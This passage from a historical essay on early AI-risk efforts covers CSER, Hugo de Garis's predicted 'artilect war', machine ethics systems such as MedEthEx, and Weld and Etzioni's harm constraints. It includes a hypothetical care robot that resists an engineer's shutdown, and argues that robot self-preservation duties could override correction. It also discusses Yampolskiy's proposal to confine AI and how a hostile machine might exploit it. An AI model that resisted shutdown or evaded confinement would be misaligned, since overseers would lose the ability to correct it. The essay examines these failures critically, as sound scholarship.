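Rees gave the Cambridge centre standing. Stephen Hawking and other eminent scientists joined the advisory board, and Tallinn admired how cleverly Rees, who sits in the House of Lords, balanced the "craziness" of the message against how people would perceive it. This was useful, but Tallinn would probably have found somewhere else to spend his money anyway. He was already giving to the Singularity Institute, and he later co-founded the Future of Life Institute in the United States. Bostrom guessed that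 the Cambridge project, if it succeeded, might add about a fifth to all the effort going into humanity's long-term survival. That was a friend's estimate at a hopeful moment, and it also shows how little effort was going into the problem at the time.

### The center's work on AI

The center helped organize the 2015 conference in Puerto Rico, which led to an open letter calling for research on safe and beneficial AI. doc.surf's encyclopedia entry *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk* also lists a 2016 spin-off (the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, led by Price) and a series of academic conferences from 2017. By 2018 the Cambridge center had about twenty researchers across all its subjects.

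Much of the centre's AI research has been about governance, meaning the laws, standards and institutions that might keep AI safe. Maas's 2022 overview, *A primer and some reflections on recent CSER work*, focuses on governance, though he thought it covered less than half of what his colleagues had done in the previous few years. The centre's researchers also contributed to a report arguing that chips and data centers may be the most effective targets for AI policy, which the University of Cambridge described in *Aim policies at 'hardware' to ensure AI safety, say experts*. This work takes up the verification problem that Joy raised but did not pursue. Most research on how to build a system that accepts correction has happened elsewhere.

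An undated CSER staff list from when the historian Matthew Connelly was director includes 18 full-time staff, nine of them research associates or senior research associates. The alumni include several people known for work on AI, such as Burden, Matthijs Maas and Jess Whittlestone. Ó hÉigeartaigh is also among the alumni and now directs a program called AI: Futures and Responsibility.

In 2026 the center belongs to Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity and can train newcomers through a one-year master's degree in global risk. The course covers AI, geopolitics, nuclear risks, pandemics and disasters, according to the University of Cambridge's *Teaching Associate*, a job advertisement. CSaP's *Dr Alexandru Marcoci*, a profile from the university's science and policy center, lists an assistant professor at CSER whose post is specifically for AI and who works on its risks and governance.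 The center also has a new director, S.M. Amadae. In May 2026 the University of Cambridge's *Articles about 'S.M Amadae'* reported that Cambridge was helping to launch an open course on nuclear weapons.

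## Hugo de Garis and the predicted war over intelligent machines

Unlike Joy and Rees, Hugo de Garis tried to build intelligent machines. An Australian computer scientist born in 1947, he spent most of two decades in Japan, Belgium, the United States and China working on what he called artificial brains. He also often warned that work like his might end in a war that killed billions of people.

De Garis's warning is older than Joy's. In *The 21st. Century Artilect*, written in May 1989, de Garis (1990) predicted that brain-like computers would arrive within one or two generations and eventually become the world's main political issue. If Joy and Rees failed to start research because they lacked technical skill in AI and a laboratory, de Garis should have done better.

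### The artificial brains

De Garis began with very small neural networks. For his doctorate in Brussels, which he started at 40, he used at most 16 artificial neurons, each connected to all 16, for a total of 256 connections. He wrote the strength of each connection as eight binary digits, so 2,048 ones and zeros described a 16-neuron network.

In a draft of *The Artilect War*, de Garis (2001) explains how he improved these networks by imitating evolution. A computer generates perhaps a hundred random strings, builds a network from each, and lets each network control a pair of stick legs on a screen. It discards the strings whose legs walk the shortest distance, copies the others with small random changes, and swaps parts between them. After hundreds of rounds the legs walk quite well, although nobody has designed the network or needs to know how it works.

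Other networks could make a simulated creature turn, detect a signal, or decide when to switch movements. De Garis reasoned that wiring enough of these modules together would make a brain, but his computer slowed noticeably with only a dozen. In 1992 an engineer told him about chips that software can rewire, and he realized he could run the evolution much faster directly on a chip. He gave a seminar, wrote papers and spoke at conferences. By 2001 "evolvable hardware" had its own conferences and journals, and de Garis called himself the father of the field.

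In 1993, at a laboratory in Kyoto, de Garis announced that he would build a brain of a billion neurons by 2001. Most researchers were then using tens or hundreds of neurons, and people laughed at him. Michael Korkin, an engineer in Colorado, built the necessary machine on a small budget. The manufacturer stopped selling the chips, so Korkin had to test the remaining ones himself, and the machine was not ready for real experiments until mid-2000. De Garis, Korkin and Shimohara wrote in *ATR's "CAM-Brain Machine" (CBM) and Artificial Brains*, a technical report from April 2000, that the machine could evolve a module of about 1,000 neurons in about a second.

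By 2001 the machine had room for 75 million neurons. De Garis thought this was not bad, since it was only about a factor of ten short of his target. To fill it, he would have had to evolve up to 64,000 modules one at a time and work out how to connect them, but he was still testing single modules. Some would not evolve at all, and he had no theory to explain why. He admitted that he still had no brain to show people and that some journalists were getting impatient.

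By then he had left Kyoto, where his division cut about two-thirds of its hundred or so researchers at the end of 1999. He moved to Starlab, a private laboratory in Brussels, and won a million-dollar grant from the Brussels government to build a brain that would give a small robot hundreds of behaviors. Starlab went bankrupt in 2001. He then headed a "brain builder" group at Utah State University, where he published his last paper on the Kyoto machine in 2002. He left for China in 2006.

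In *The China-Brain Project*, de Garis, Zhou and colleagues describe a four-year effort at Xiamen University with about twenty people and 10.5 million yuan, roughly $1.5 million. They hoped to connect at least 10,000 modules into a brain that could control a walking robot by the end of 2011. After six months they had modules that recognized faces, shoes and mobile phones. The shoe detector rejected faces about 95 percent of the time. They used the manufacturer's software for the robot's movements and did not try to evolve walking, although de Garis had done so as a student. He retired in late 2010, and there is no sign that anyone finished the brain.

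De Garis was right that large neural networks would matter, but wrong about how to make them. Engineers train today's networks by calculating how each connection should change to reduce errors, which is far more efficient than trying random changes.

### From godlike machines to war

De Garis published *The Artilect War* as a book in 2005 and set out its argument step by step in a 2008 paper of the same name. "Artilect", short for "artificial intellect", is his word for a machine of godlike intelligence.

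De Garis started by estimating how much faster than a human brain a machine could be. He expected chips to store one bit of information per atom by about 2020. An apple-sized object contains about 10²⁴ atoms, and if each can switch 10¹⁵ times a second, the object can process about 10³⁹ bits a second. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with 10⁴ connections each. If every connection carries ten bits a second, the brain processes about 10¹⁶ bits a second, so the apple-sized machine is faster by a factor of about 10²³.

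Chips came nowhere near one bit per atom by 2020. Raw speed is also not intelligence, as de Garis acknowledged in 2008 when he noted that the best supercomputers nearly matched the brain's processing rate but were "far from being intelligent by human standards". He was counting on molecule-sized robots to explore the brain and reveal how its circuits produce thought, so that engineers could copy them. That hasn't happened, but his argument doesn't depend on it, because people could quarrel just as bitterly over machines only somewhat more capable than themselves.

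De Garis thought the development of "artilects", his term for massively intelligent machines, would be very hard to stop, because companies would sell smarter household robots every year and neither the American nor the Chinese military could risk letting the other get ahead in robot soldiers. As the gap between robots and people narrowed, he expected people to divide into "Cosmists", who want artilects built, and "Terrans", who do not.

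De Garis argues for the Cosmists partly through a story in which visitors from space came to Earth three billion years ago and altered every bacterium so that none could ever evolve into many-celled life. There would have been no animals, no Einstein and no Beethoven's Ninth. He thought that would have been a tragedy, even though many-celled creatures went on to eat countless bacteria, and that never building artilects would be a tragedy on a cosmic scale. The comparison leaves out the fact that people, unlike bacteria, want to go on living.

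The Terrans reply that people swat mosquitoes without a thought, and artilects might treat people the same way. They argue that nobody can calculate this risk, so the only way to be sure of avoiding it is never to build artilects. Their position is close to Joy's relinquishment, except that the Terrans would kill to enforce it.

De Garis expected war because he thought the Terrans could not win once artilects existed, so they would have to strike first. The Cosmists would foresee this and arm themselves in advance. He did not think people could escape the conflict by merging with machines, because even a grain of added circuitry would do nearly all of a person's thinking, and the Terrans would see only an artilect in human disguise. To estimate the deaths, he extended the curve from the Napoleonic Wars (1 million), the First World War (20 million) and the Second (50 to 100 million) to the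 late twenty-first century. This gave a toll in the billions, which he called "gigadeath".

This last part of the argument is the weakest. A curve through three wars predicts very little, and no war since 1945 has killed as many people as the Second World War, although weapons have become far deadlier. De Garis also relied on votes he held after his talks. He had expected about 10 percent of his listeners to be Cosmists, and usually about half were. But people who attend a lecture on godlike machines are not typical of the public, and voting for artilects doesn't show that someone would fight for them. He insisted that people must either build artilects or not, yet his own policy was a compromise. He wanted brain research to continue for decades, while the machines were useful and not yet dangerous, and wanted people to decide later whether to stop.

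De Garis said the objection that made him think most came from a reader, who argued that the two camps would have no time to form if machines improved fast enough. He agreed that if only a few years separated the first signs of real intelligence from explosive growth, the only possible war would be between people and artilects. He expected decades, because he thought it would take at least fifty years even to begin making real achievements in artificial brains. Yet in the same draft he predicted a brain-building industry worth a trillion dollars a year within twenty years. The timing matters for researchers because politics may come too late if the change is fast, and people will then depend on how engineers designed the machines.

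### Why de Garis thought safe design was hopeless

De Garis described himself as publicly Terran and privately Cosmist. The Nazis had murdered his second wife's mother at Auschwitz, and it horrified him that history might remember him as the "father of gigadeath". He lay awake looking for a way to avoid the war but did not find one.

De Garis very much doubted that anyone could build artilects that would not harm people, largely because of the way he built brains himself. An engineer who evolves a network looks only at how well it performs. He thought a patient engineer might work out how a single module functions, but that this would be little help in designing another. A machine with as many connections as a human brain would be far too complex to design, so engineers would have to evolve it, and nobody could predict how it would behave. He called Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics,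 which require robots to protect and obey people, naive.

By 2012 de Garis was attacking the people who worked on safe design. 33rd Square's *Hugo De Garis Falls Out With The Transhumanists* (2012) summarizes his essay against the Singularity Institute, which believed safe design was possible, and against transhumanists, who want to use technology to extend human abilities. He called the idea that an artilect would stay friendly however it modified itself "intellectually contemptible", because it assumed that people could anticipate the motives of something vastly more intelligent. He argued that the only way to find out what such a machine would do was to run it, and by then it would be too late. He added that cosmic rays might damage its tiny circuits and change its goals. He also argued that funding the institute was pointless, because Terran politicians would outlaw artilects whatever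 it said.

The concern about cosmic rays is easy to answer, because engineers already protect computers against them by storing extra data that lets the machines correct errors. The expected ban is hard to reconcile with de Garis's earlier view that military rivalry would make artilects almost unstoppable. The writer at 33rd Square thought that someone would build them even if governments outlawed them, and that people would then badly need a safe design.

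The argument from complexity is much better. Researchers can now interpret parts of large neural networks, but they still cannot reliably inspect a network and predict what it will do. De Garis took this difficulty as a reason to give up on safe design, though it could also be a reason to study such networks harder or to look for other ways of building AI.

Ben Goertzel, who helped lead the language team on the China project, shared the doubt but drew a different conclusion. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) wrote that nobody was likely to find a way to guarantee the behavior of a machine far more intelligent than people. A mathematical proof would probably require major advances in mathematics, an exact definition of friendliness, and perhaps a formal description of the physical world. But they thought people could still improve the odds,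 for example by teaching a system ethics through long interaction with people as it developed, and by keeping the early stages of its self-improvement slow. Like the legal scholar John McGinnis, they expected a ban on advanced AI to fail.

Researchers could work on these suggestions. Goertzel and Pitt did not estimate how much any of them would help, and their advice to develop advanced AI sooner was convenient for people already trying to build it. Still, their basic point is right. Better odds matter a great deal to anyone who expects the machines to come anyway, as de Garis usually did, although they would not satisfy a Terran who accepts only zero risk.

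### Skill, money and followers

De Garis wanted other people to take up the subject. He asked philosophers to create a field of "artilect ethics" to consider questions such as what rights artilects should have. He spent about a year trying to persuade Peter Singer, the Princeton ethicist, to write a book on it. Singer replied that he was not sure whether de Garis's ideas were those of a "total flake" or a "genius ahead of his time".

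De Garis spoke mostly to journalists. He had learned how in the 1980s, when he campaigned against men having to support their wives and appeared in the media more than 150 times. He thought a Hollywood film would be the best way to spread his warning.

People who might have done technical work on the problem heard about de Garis early. In August 1997 Hal Finney, a programmer, described de Garis's ideas to the Extropians mailing list, where the Singularity Institute later found some of its supporters. Finney (1997) compared de Garis's forecast with Moravec's in that post, *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*. De Garis also had closer ties to these circles than Joy or Rees did. He joined the advisory board of Goertzel's AI company, Novamente, in 2006, according to Transhumanism Wiki's *Hugo de Garis*.

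A lack of technical skill cannot explain why de Garis's warning led to no research. He had a doctorate in AI and laboratories in several countries, and by his own account he had already started one research field, evolvable hardware. That field spread because he gave other engineers a technique they could try and improve. His warning offered them no technique, because he didn't believe any would work. He won about $2.5 million in funding in Brussels and Xiamen, but all of it was for building brains, and he had no safety research to propose.

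De Garis's standing among other researchers complicates the comparison. He had promised an artificial brain with a billion neurons and had not produced one, so he was easy to dismiss. A more respected AI builder with the same fears might have found more followers.

De Garis kept giving interviews after he retired. Singularity Weblog's *Hugo de Garis on AI*, an introduction to a 2012 interview, still puts the war in the second half of the century. Lifeboat Foundation's *Are We the Bootloader for Superintelligence?* announces a more recent interview, apparently with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. De Garis is impressed by current AI systems and treats them almost as intellectual companions. He remains torn about whether to build artilects, and doubts that people can keep control of machines that improve themselves. Yampolskiy shares that doubt, but he has made the limits of control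 a subject of research, and one of his books is called *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable*.

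## The machine ethicists and their separate research community

While de Garis was trying to interest Peter Singer in the ethics of godlike machines, other philosophers were beginning to work with computer scientists on the morals of ordinary ones. Their field, machine ethics, has been active for more than twenty years. Its founders were outside the rationalist and effective-altruist network, and one of their aims was to stop machines from doing harm. Machine ethics is therefore the strongest challenge to the claim that early outside concern about AI led to no lasting research.

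Machine ethics is a counterexample to the claim that early outside warnings about AI produced no lasting research programs, if AI safety is defined broadly. Whether it is still a counterexample when AI safety covers only loss of control depends on which machines the ethicists had in mind.

### From one article to a research area

Colin Allen had mostly studied animal minds, but he had also taken graduate courses in AI. In 2010 he told an interviewer for the Austrian Ministry of Defence that he was not an ethicist, so he had taken his idea for an article on moral machines to a colleague who was, Gary Varner. Allen wanted to know whether a computer could work out what Kant's or Bentham's theory requires. He and Varner published "Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent" with Jason Zinser in 2000, the year of Joy's essay. The paper discussed a "moral Turing test", which a machine would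 pass if judges who questioned it about morality could not tell it from a person.

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist at the University of Hartford, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Connecticut, had a similar idea at about the same time. A US government research grant, reproduced in TREA's *SGER*, was for two prototype systems, a paper answering objections to machine ethics, a website and a symposium.

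The main American AI society held the symposium in the fall of 2005. Anderson and Anderson, in *Robot Be Good*, call it the first international symposium on machine ethics. Its contents page, AAAI (2005), lists 19 papers, which covered Kantian robots, utilitarian robots, Asimov's laws and the legal status of machines. Computer scientists had touched on the subject before. In 1994, for example, Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni designed a planning program that would avoid causing harm.

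Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, submitted *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2005) to the 2005 AAAI Symposium on Machine Ethics. He argued that people must live with the competitive motives evolution gave them but can choose the motives of the machines they build, and he wanted a political movement to regulate the machines' motives. The symposium rejected the paper and offered him a poster instead. In his *Rebuttal to Reviews for 2005 AAAI Symposium on Machine Ethics*, Hibbard complained that it had also rejected a paper on such issues by a well-known writer on AI ethics. He wrote that the one accepted paper that discussed Joy's essay did so only to rebut it.

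Hibbard was not a neutral judge of his own rejection, and the paper may have been weak. But his account fits the contents page, where no title mentions superintelligence. Researchers might have begun to study the control of very capable machines at the 2005 meeting, but they mostly discussed other things.

The area grew quickly after that. In 2006 the magazine *IEEE Intelligent Systems* printed an issue with several articles on machine ethics. In 2009 Oxford University Press published *Moral Machines*, by Allen and the ethicist Wendell Wallach. Wallach and Allen distinguished top-down methods, in which programmers give a machine an ethical theory, from bottom-up methods, in which it learns from examples or experience. They thought a good system might need both. They left speculative dangers to the last chapter, where they remarked that far more people had written about such futures than about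 how to build moral decision-making into a machine.

According to an old copy of Wikipedia's article *Machine ethics*, about 100 of the book's roughly 450 sources dealt with major questions of machine ethics. In 2011, the Andersons edited a collection for Cambridge University Press that grew out of the symposium. By then, machine ethics had a meeting, a textbook of sorts and an anthology, all produced through ordinary academic channels.

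### How MedEthEx learned a rule

The Andersons' best-known early system, MedEthEx, shows what machine ethicists could work on. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes the simpler program the team began with, called Jeremy after Jeremy Bentham. A user estimated how much pleasure or displeasure each action would bring each person, from 2 to −2, and how likely it was (0.8, 0.5 or 0.2). Jeremy multiplied the two numbers, added up the results for each action and recommended the one with the highest total. A flaw in this method is that it can justify killing one person to save five.

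The team turned to the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that people have several duties, any of which can give way to a stronger one. Ross relied on intuition to decide which duty is stronger, and the team wanted a computer to learn this from examples.

MedEthEx deals with one kind of dilemma, in which a competent adult patient has refused a treatment and the health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. A person scores each action on three duties, which are to avoid harm, do good and respect the patient's autonomy. Scores run from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for the fullest satisfaction. For autonomy, trying again always scores −1. Accepting scores +2 if the worker believes the refusal is fully autonomous, and +1 if it rests on something like a false belief or an irrational fear.

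In one training case, a patient's long-standing religious beliefs forbid an antibiotic that would almost certainly cure a deadly infection. Trying again to persuade the patient scores +2 for harm, +2 for good and −1 for autonomy, while accepting the refusal scores −2, −2 and +2. The team considers accepting the right answer. Subtracting the scores for trying again from those for accepting gives −4, −4 and +3. The table shows these differences for all four training cases.

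| What the patient refuses, and why | Right answer | Avoiding harm | Doing good | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A life-saving antibiotic, on religious grounds | Accept | −4 | −4 | +3 |
| A drug that might ease some symptoms, because of false rumors | Accept | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| Chemotherapy that would add a few months of life, because he has convinced himself he has no cancer | Try again | +2 | +2 | −2 |
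| Safe surgery on a disfiguring growth, apparently out of depression | Try again | 0 | +4 | −2 |

The team also gave the program four wrong examples, made by swapping the two actions. The program then searched for logical rules that fitted all the right examples and none of the wrong ones, a technique called inductive logic programming. It found four rules, each setting minimums for the three differences. An action is preferable if it meets all the minimums in any one rule.

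For example, one rule requires at least −1 for harm, −3 for good and −1 for autonomy. Accepting the patient's refusal, which was based on rumors, scores 0, −2 and +2, so it meets the rule. If the drug would have greatly improved the patient's life, the score for good would be −4, and no rule would favor accepting.

Under the four rules, the worker should challenge a refusal that is not fully autonomous if accepting it would allow any avoidable harm or deprive the patient of a large benefit. The dilemma has only 18 possible cases, because there are three levels of harm, three of benefit and two of autonomy. After training on four of them, the program handled the other 14 correctly by the team's standard.

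This was a weak test. The right answers came from a book by two bioethicists, Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, and from the project's own ethicist, whose views, the team said, reflected a general consensus. No outside panel checked them. Half of the 18 cases are also easy, because the right answer is always to accept a fully autonomous refusal. The hardest moral judgment comes before the program starts, when somebody has to decide whether the man with the growth is depressed or has accepted it.

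But MedEthEx gave researchers something they could improve, which Joy and Rees had not. Anyone who disagreed with it could change a score, add a case and see whether the rules changed. Researchers could also replace the method. *Building an Algorithmic Advisory System for Moral Decision Making* describes a later medical adviser that starts from the same textbook principles but uses a different kind of machine learning, in which a network represents how features of a case affect one another.

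### Choosing rightly and accepting correction

MedEthEx recommends one of two actions that people have already described to it, and a doctor can ignore its advice. The Andersons hoped eventually to build machines that would follow ethical principles themselves, but they had in mind machines of limited ability in a particular domain. They wanted such a machine to choose rightly, whereas the Singularity Institute wanted to know how people could still correct a machine once it could outthink them.

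Suppose a care robot scores its duties as MedEthEx does and is about to give a patient a heart drug. An engineer who has found a fault reaches for the off switch. The robot calculates that stopping now would seriously harm the patient, while a ten-minute delay would only annoy the engineer, so it holds her off and gives the drug. Judged by its rule and the information it has, the robot has done the right thing, and we would expect a nurse to finish the job too. But it has failed a test of corrigibility, because it did not let the engineer stop it. The fault might be a tenfold error in the dose, and the robot would then be dangerous because it relies on its own scores.

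If a clumsy robot fails, an engineer can take out the battery, and the failure affects only one patient. But engineers may not get a second chance to correct a machine that can foresee what they will do.

The Andersons discussed self-preservation in robots without treating it as a problem. In the 2021 interview *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues), Michael Anderson said that a robot clearly has "a duty to maintain itself". This duty should give way when the user faces great harm, but it might take priority when the robot's other duties are less pressing. He explained that the robot has to preserve its ability to serve its user, which is close to Omohundro's argument about self-preservation.

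Susan Leigh Anderson added that no duty should be absolute. This is sensible for human ethics, but it means a stronger duty could override a robot's duty to accept shutdown. Even if designers gave that duty a very large weight, the robot would still decide for itself whether the weight was large enough.

The Andersons had considered the possibility of a machine turning bad, and in 2007 they argued that machine ethics might be a more realistic answer to Joy's fears than relinquishment. They suggested that people favor themselves partly because evolution made them compete, and that engineers could build machines without this tendency. If Omohundro is right, however, a machine's goal alone can give it a reason to protect itself, even without evolved selfishness.

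They chose their subject partly for tactical reasons. Michael Anderson said in 2021 that he and his wife had deliberately kept to immediate, practical concerns because people thought machine ethics was science fiction. Allen wrote in *The Future of Moral Machines* (2011) that many of his colleagues thought the idea of moral machines was a kind of joke. He was himself skeptical of a coming singularity. Studying small machines helped make the subject respectable, but it left the larger danger to people who worried less about how their work was seen.

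### Yampolskiy's objection and the reply

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thought machine ethicists were taking the wrong approach to safety. In *Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering* (2013), he complained that most of their papers merely repeated that machines need ethics and argued over whose ethics to use. He wrote that no moral code could satisfy all of humanity because people disagree about morality, and that copying human behavior would not help because people sometimes act immorally. He wanted machines that were "inherently safe and law abiding" and did not debate right and wrong.

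Yampolskiy proposed to confine a very capable machine and let it answer only "safe questions", which people could eventually answer without it. Suppose scientists have two possible cures for cancer that look equally promising, and each takes three years to test. They could ask the machine which to try first. It would answer with a single bit, which leaves little room for a hidden message. At worst, the cure would arrive three years late.

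This only limits the damage. Scientists who chose at random would lose a year and a half on average, while a hostile machine that knew the answer could make them lose three years every time. A machine restricted to such questions is also much less useful than one that can act, so its owners would always be tempted to let it out.

Yampolskiy's "grand challenge" was harder because the safety features of a machine that can design its successor must still work after thousands of rounds of redesign. He wanted each version to supply a proof of its safety that people could check. He also wanted review boards to restrict research on machines with general intelligence, and he supported this by quoting the Kaczynski passage that had alarmed Joy.

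In 2021, interviewers cited Yampolskiy's chapter and asked the Andersons whether any finite set of principles could cover every situation a machine might meet. Susan Leigh Anderson replied that for the foreseeable future machines would work in particular domains, where only a limited number of moral considerations arise. Michael Anderson said that people faced the same difficulty. The Andersons believed that a machine should learn only from cases on which ethicists agree, and they had long held that machines should not make controversial life-and-death decisions by themselves.

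In *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) reply more generally that hard dilemmas are rare in daily life, and that in many domains experts and the public largely agree on how to behave. They add that keeping a machine from acting is also a moral choice, because it can mean losing benefits such as fewer road deaths.

These replies deal well with the complaint that people disagree about ethics, since a hospital robot can avoid hurting patients without settling the abortion debate. They do not answer the grand challenge, because none of them explains how a principle would survive when a machine redesigns itself. Michael Anderson said only that if superintelligent machines arrive and people have given little thought to how the machines should behave, people will probably have little say in that behavior.

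The Singularity Institute did not fully agree with Yampolskiy either, although he had been a visiting fellow there. In MIRI's *Roman Yampolskiy on AI Safety Engineering*, Muehlhauser told him that the two approaches complement each other, because constraints might be enough for today's limited systems but a fully autonomous machine with general intelligence would need goals that match what people want. Yampolskiy answered that fully autonomous machines could never be safe and that nobody should build them, though he did not expect to persuade the world. When Muehlhauser asked whether any winning option remained, Yampolskiy said he saw none that was permanent and completely safe.

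Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox, who was at the institute, moved closer to Muehlhauser's view in *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, which called for safety engineering "based on maximizing for what humans value". Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) adopted the ethicists' name for the subject in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*. They recommended theories that define value by people's ideal preferences, roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. James Moor, one of the book's editors, was a philosopher whose classification of ethical machines the Andersons used. So the two communities knew about each other and shared a few members, but they continued to work on different problems.

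### How large the area became

Tolmeijer and colleagues searched eight databases, which returned about 700 results, and followed up references by hand. They kept 49 papers describing 48 machines with some form of ethics built in. Only three of the papers are older than the 2005 symposium, and about half date from 2015 or later. The Andersons' group produced several of the machines, but most came from other teams.

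Some weaknesses also persisted. Tolmeijer and colleagues found that researchers seldom released their code, and that some tested a system only by describing a few scenarios and judging the results reasonable. In *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020), Nallur found no agreement on which ethical theory suited which domain, which technique suited which theory, or how to check objectively whether a machine had behaved ethically.

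The next generation of researchers turned to reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error from rewards. Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, found 62 relevant papers among 605 search results, though elsewhere they give the number as 48. In two of the papers, a program learns to play a vegan version of Pac-Man in which eating the ghosts is wrong. Another team trained its programs to put rubbish in a bin instead of throwing it at one another.

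Teams rarely used the same tests as one another and usually compared an ethical program with one that had no ethics, so it is hard to tell whether the methods were improving. Vishwanath and colleagues call machine ethics "not a very large area of research" and say it has no precise place in relation to AI alignment, the work of making a system pursue what its designers or users intend.

Even so, machine ethics meets the definition of a research program. It had problems that other people could work on, places to publish, universities through which newcomers could join, and some money. The American grant helped start it, and Swiss science and defense funds later paid for part of the survey by Tolmeijer and colleagues. It is harder to establish that anyone worked on it full time, since the founders were professors with other duties.

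Machine ethicists never developed many ties to the people working on loss of control. Tolmeijer and colleagues leave "Friendly AI" out of their survey because they consider it theoretical, and a footnote credits the term to Yampolskiy, although Yudkowsky coined it. Careful scholars could evidently review twenty years of work on ethical machines without needing to know much about the Singularity Institute.

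### Moral judgment in language models

In 2021 Michael Anderson doubted that people would accept deep learning systems, because such systems learn from unvetted data in ways nobody can inspect, so nobody can guarantee they will behave ethically. People accepted them without that guarantee. A language model learns moral judgments from enormous amounts of text and from further training on human feedback, and it has no list of scored duties that people can check when it gets something wrong.

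Two critics had anticipated more of this. Hibbard objected in 2005 that nearly all the symposium's papers on building ethical machines relied on logic, and he predicted that what a machine learned from experience would tend to override ethical rules written in logic. In 2011 the moral philosopher Jonathan Dancy, replying to Allen online, denied that people follow general moral principles at all. He suggested that neural networks might learn from past cases much as children do, and that engineers could then copy the skill from one machine to another.

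Some recent work still draws on the ideas behind MedEthEx. In 2025 Liwei Jiang and colleagues published a study of Delphi, a language model trained on 1.7 million moral judgments by ordinary people. Like the Andersons, they appealed to the philosopher John Rawls's proposal to derive ethics from considered judgments about particular cases. Unlike Delphi's training, the Andersons' method used ethicists' judgments and produced a rule that a doctor can read.

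Other work starts afresh, without drawing on earlier machine ethics. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026) reviews for software engineers what philosophers have written about AI agents. A search of the PhilPapers index on October 1, 2026, returned 140 published papers, of which 46 concerned ethics. Because the review covers the period since ChatGPT, it excludes work from before 2023, including *Moral Machines* and MedEthEx.

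## Two attempts inside the AI profession, in 1994 and 2009

Twice before 2010, mainstream AI researchers discussed among themselves the question of how to keep intelligent machines from doing harm. In 1994 Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni, computer scientists at the University of Washington, published a technical paper on it. In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, then president of the AAAI, the main American AI society, set up a panel on the long-term future of AI. Outsiders put little pressure on the profession in 1994 and only somewhat more in 2008, so the two episodes give some idea of what AI researchers would have done about safety on their own.

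### How a program could check for harm

Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, started from Isaac Asimov's rule that a robot may not injure a human being. They subtitled the paper "a call to arms" and warned that society would reject autonomous agents unless researchers could make them safe. In one of their modest examples, a robot fills a pothole as ordered but leaves a steamroller in the middle of a busy highway. In another, a "softbot", or software robot, frees up disk space by deleting irreplaceable files. Wiener's bottle factory had the same fault, but Weld and Etzioni put it in a form that programmers could work on.

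Weld and Etzioni's softbot was a planner, a program that holds a list of facts about the world and a list of actions, each of which makes some facts true and others false. It searches for a series of actions that reaches the goal. They could have scored every possible state of the world and told the softbot to find the best plan, but in the worst case it would have had to examine every plan. Instead, they added two kinds of constraint that took less computation to check.

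A "dont-disturb" constraint names a condition that the agent must not make false at any step of its plan. A "restore" constraint is weaker, because the condition only has to hold again at the end. The user's orders rank between the two. The agent must refuse an order that it can carry out only by breaking a dont-disturb constraint, but it may break a restore constraint if there is no other way to do what the user asked.

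Suppose a user wants disk use below 90 percent and has set the constraint that every file must be on the disk or on a backup tape. Before adding a step that deletes paper.tex, which is not on tape, the planner compares each effect of the deletion with each constraint. Deleting the file would violate the constraint, because the file would then be in neither place. The planner can then respond in four ways.

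1. It can disavow the threat if the effect was already true at the start. This would work if paper.tex did not exist, but it does.
2. It can confront the threat if the action does harm only in certain circumstances, by preventing those circumstances. Deleting a file always removes it, so this fails too.
3. It can evade the threat by making the other half of the constraint true, which here means copying paper.tex to tape first.
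4. It can refuse the action and look for another way to free up space.

So the planner either backs up the file before deleting it or leaves it alone. The check is fast because its running time grows only with the number of effects and the length of the constraint.

For restore constraints, the planner first works out how to reach the goal and then adds steps to clean up. An agent that decompresses mail files to search them, for example, compresses them again afterwards. Weld and Etzioni admitted that the planner may choose an irreversible action even when a reversible one would also have reached the goal. They had not met this problem in practice, partly because most actions on a computer or in a kitchen can be undone.

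A more serious limit is that somebody has to think of each condition and write it down. The method also assumes that the agent knows everything relevant about the world and is the only thing that changes it. A person reaching for the off switch can't appear in such a model, so the question of corrigibility could not arise in the paper.

Asimov's law also forbids a robot to let people come to harm through inaction. Weld and Etzioni suspected that an agent that followed this part would be "extremely annoying" to users and might spend all its time looking for dangers instead of working. They ended with a list of open questions, including whether constraints like theirs were the right way to represent harm.

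### Who answered the call

At least four papers followed up on the call between 2000 and 2006. The most substantial was *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (2000), by Diana Gordon, later Diana Spears, of the US Naval Research Laboratory. It examined agents that learn. Such an agent may change its plan after engineers have checked that it is safe, and the changed plan may be unsafe.

Gordon's example was a lander and two rovers on another planet. One rule might be that a rover never delivers data while the lander is transmitting to Earth. A program can check that the plan obeys this rule by searching every state the machines could reach, but the work grows exponentially with the number of machines. Gordon proved that some kinds of learned change can never break certain kinds of rule, so the agent doesn't need to check again after making them. For other changes, the program rechecked only the affected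 part of the plan, in one case up to half a billion times faster than starting over.

This is a smaller version of Yampolskiy's later "grand challenge" of keeping a machine safe through repeated redesign. The smaller problem was much easier because Gordon's agents could revise a small plan but not the program that checked it.

David Pynadath and Milind Tambe called their 2002 paper a response to the call to arms. *Asimov's Laws* (Gordon-Spears, 2003) surveyed progress and cited 15 works, including Peter Turney's 1991 article "Controlling super-intelligent machines". So at least one person in this small group knew that someone had raised the larger problem. *Asimovian Multiagents* (Schurr, Varakantham and colleagues, 2006) applied Asimov's laws to teams of people and software agents.

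Other researchers worked on related questions. The contents page of AAAI's 2002 symposium *Safe Learning Agents* lists ten papers, including "User-Agent Value Alignment", a title that would fit in at a conference today. A series of workshops followed from 2004 to 2006. The resulting book, *Safety and Security in Multiagent Systems* (Barley, Mouratidis and colleagues, 2009), reprinted Weld and Etzioni's 1994 paper.

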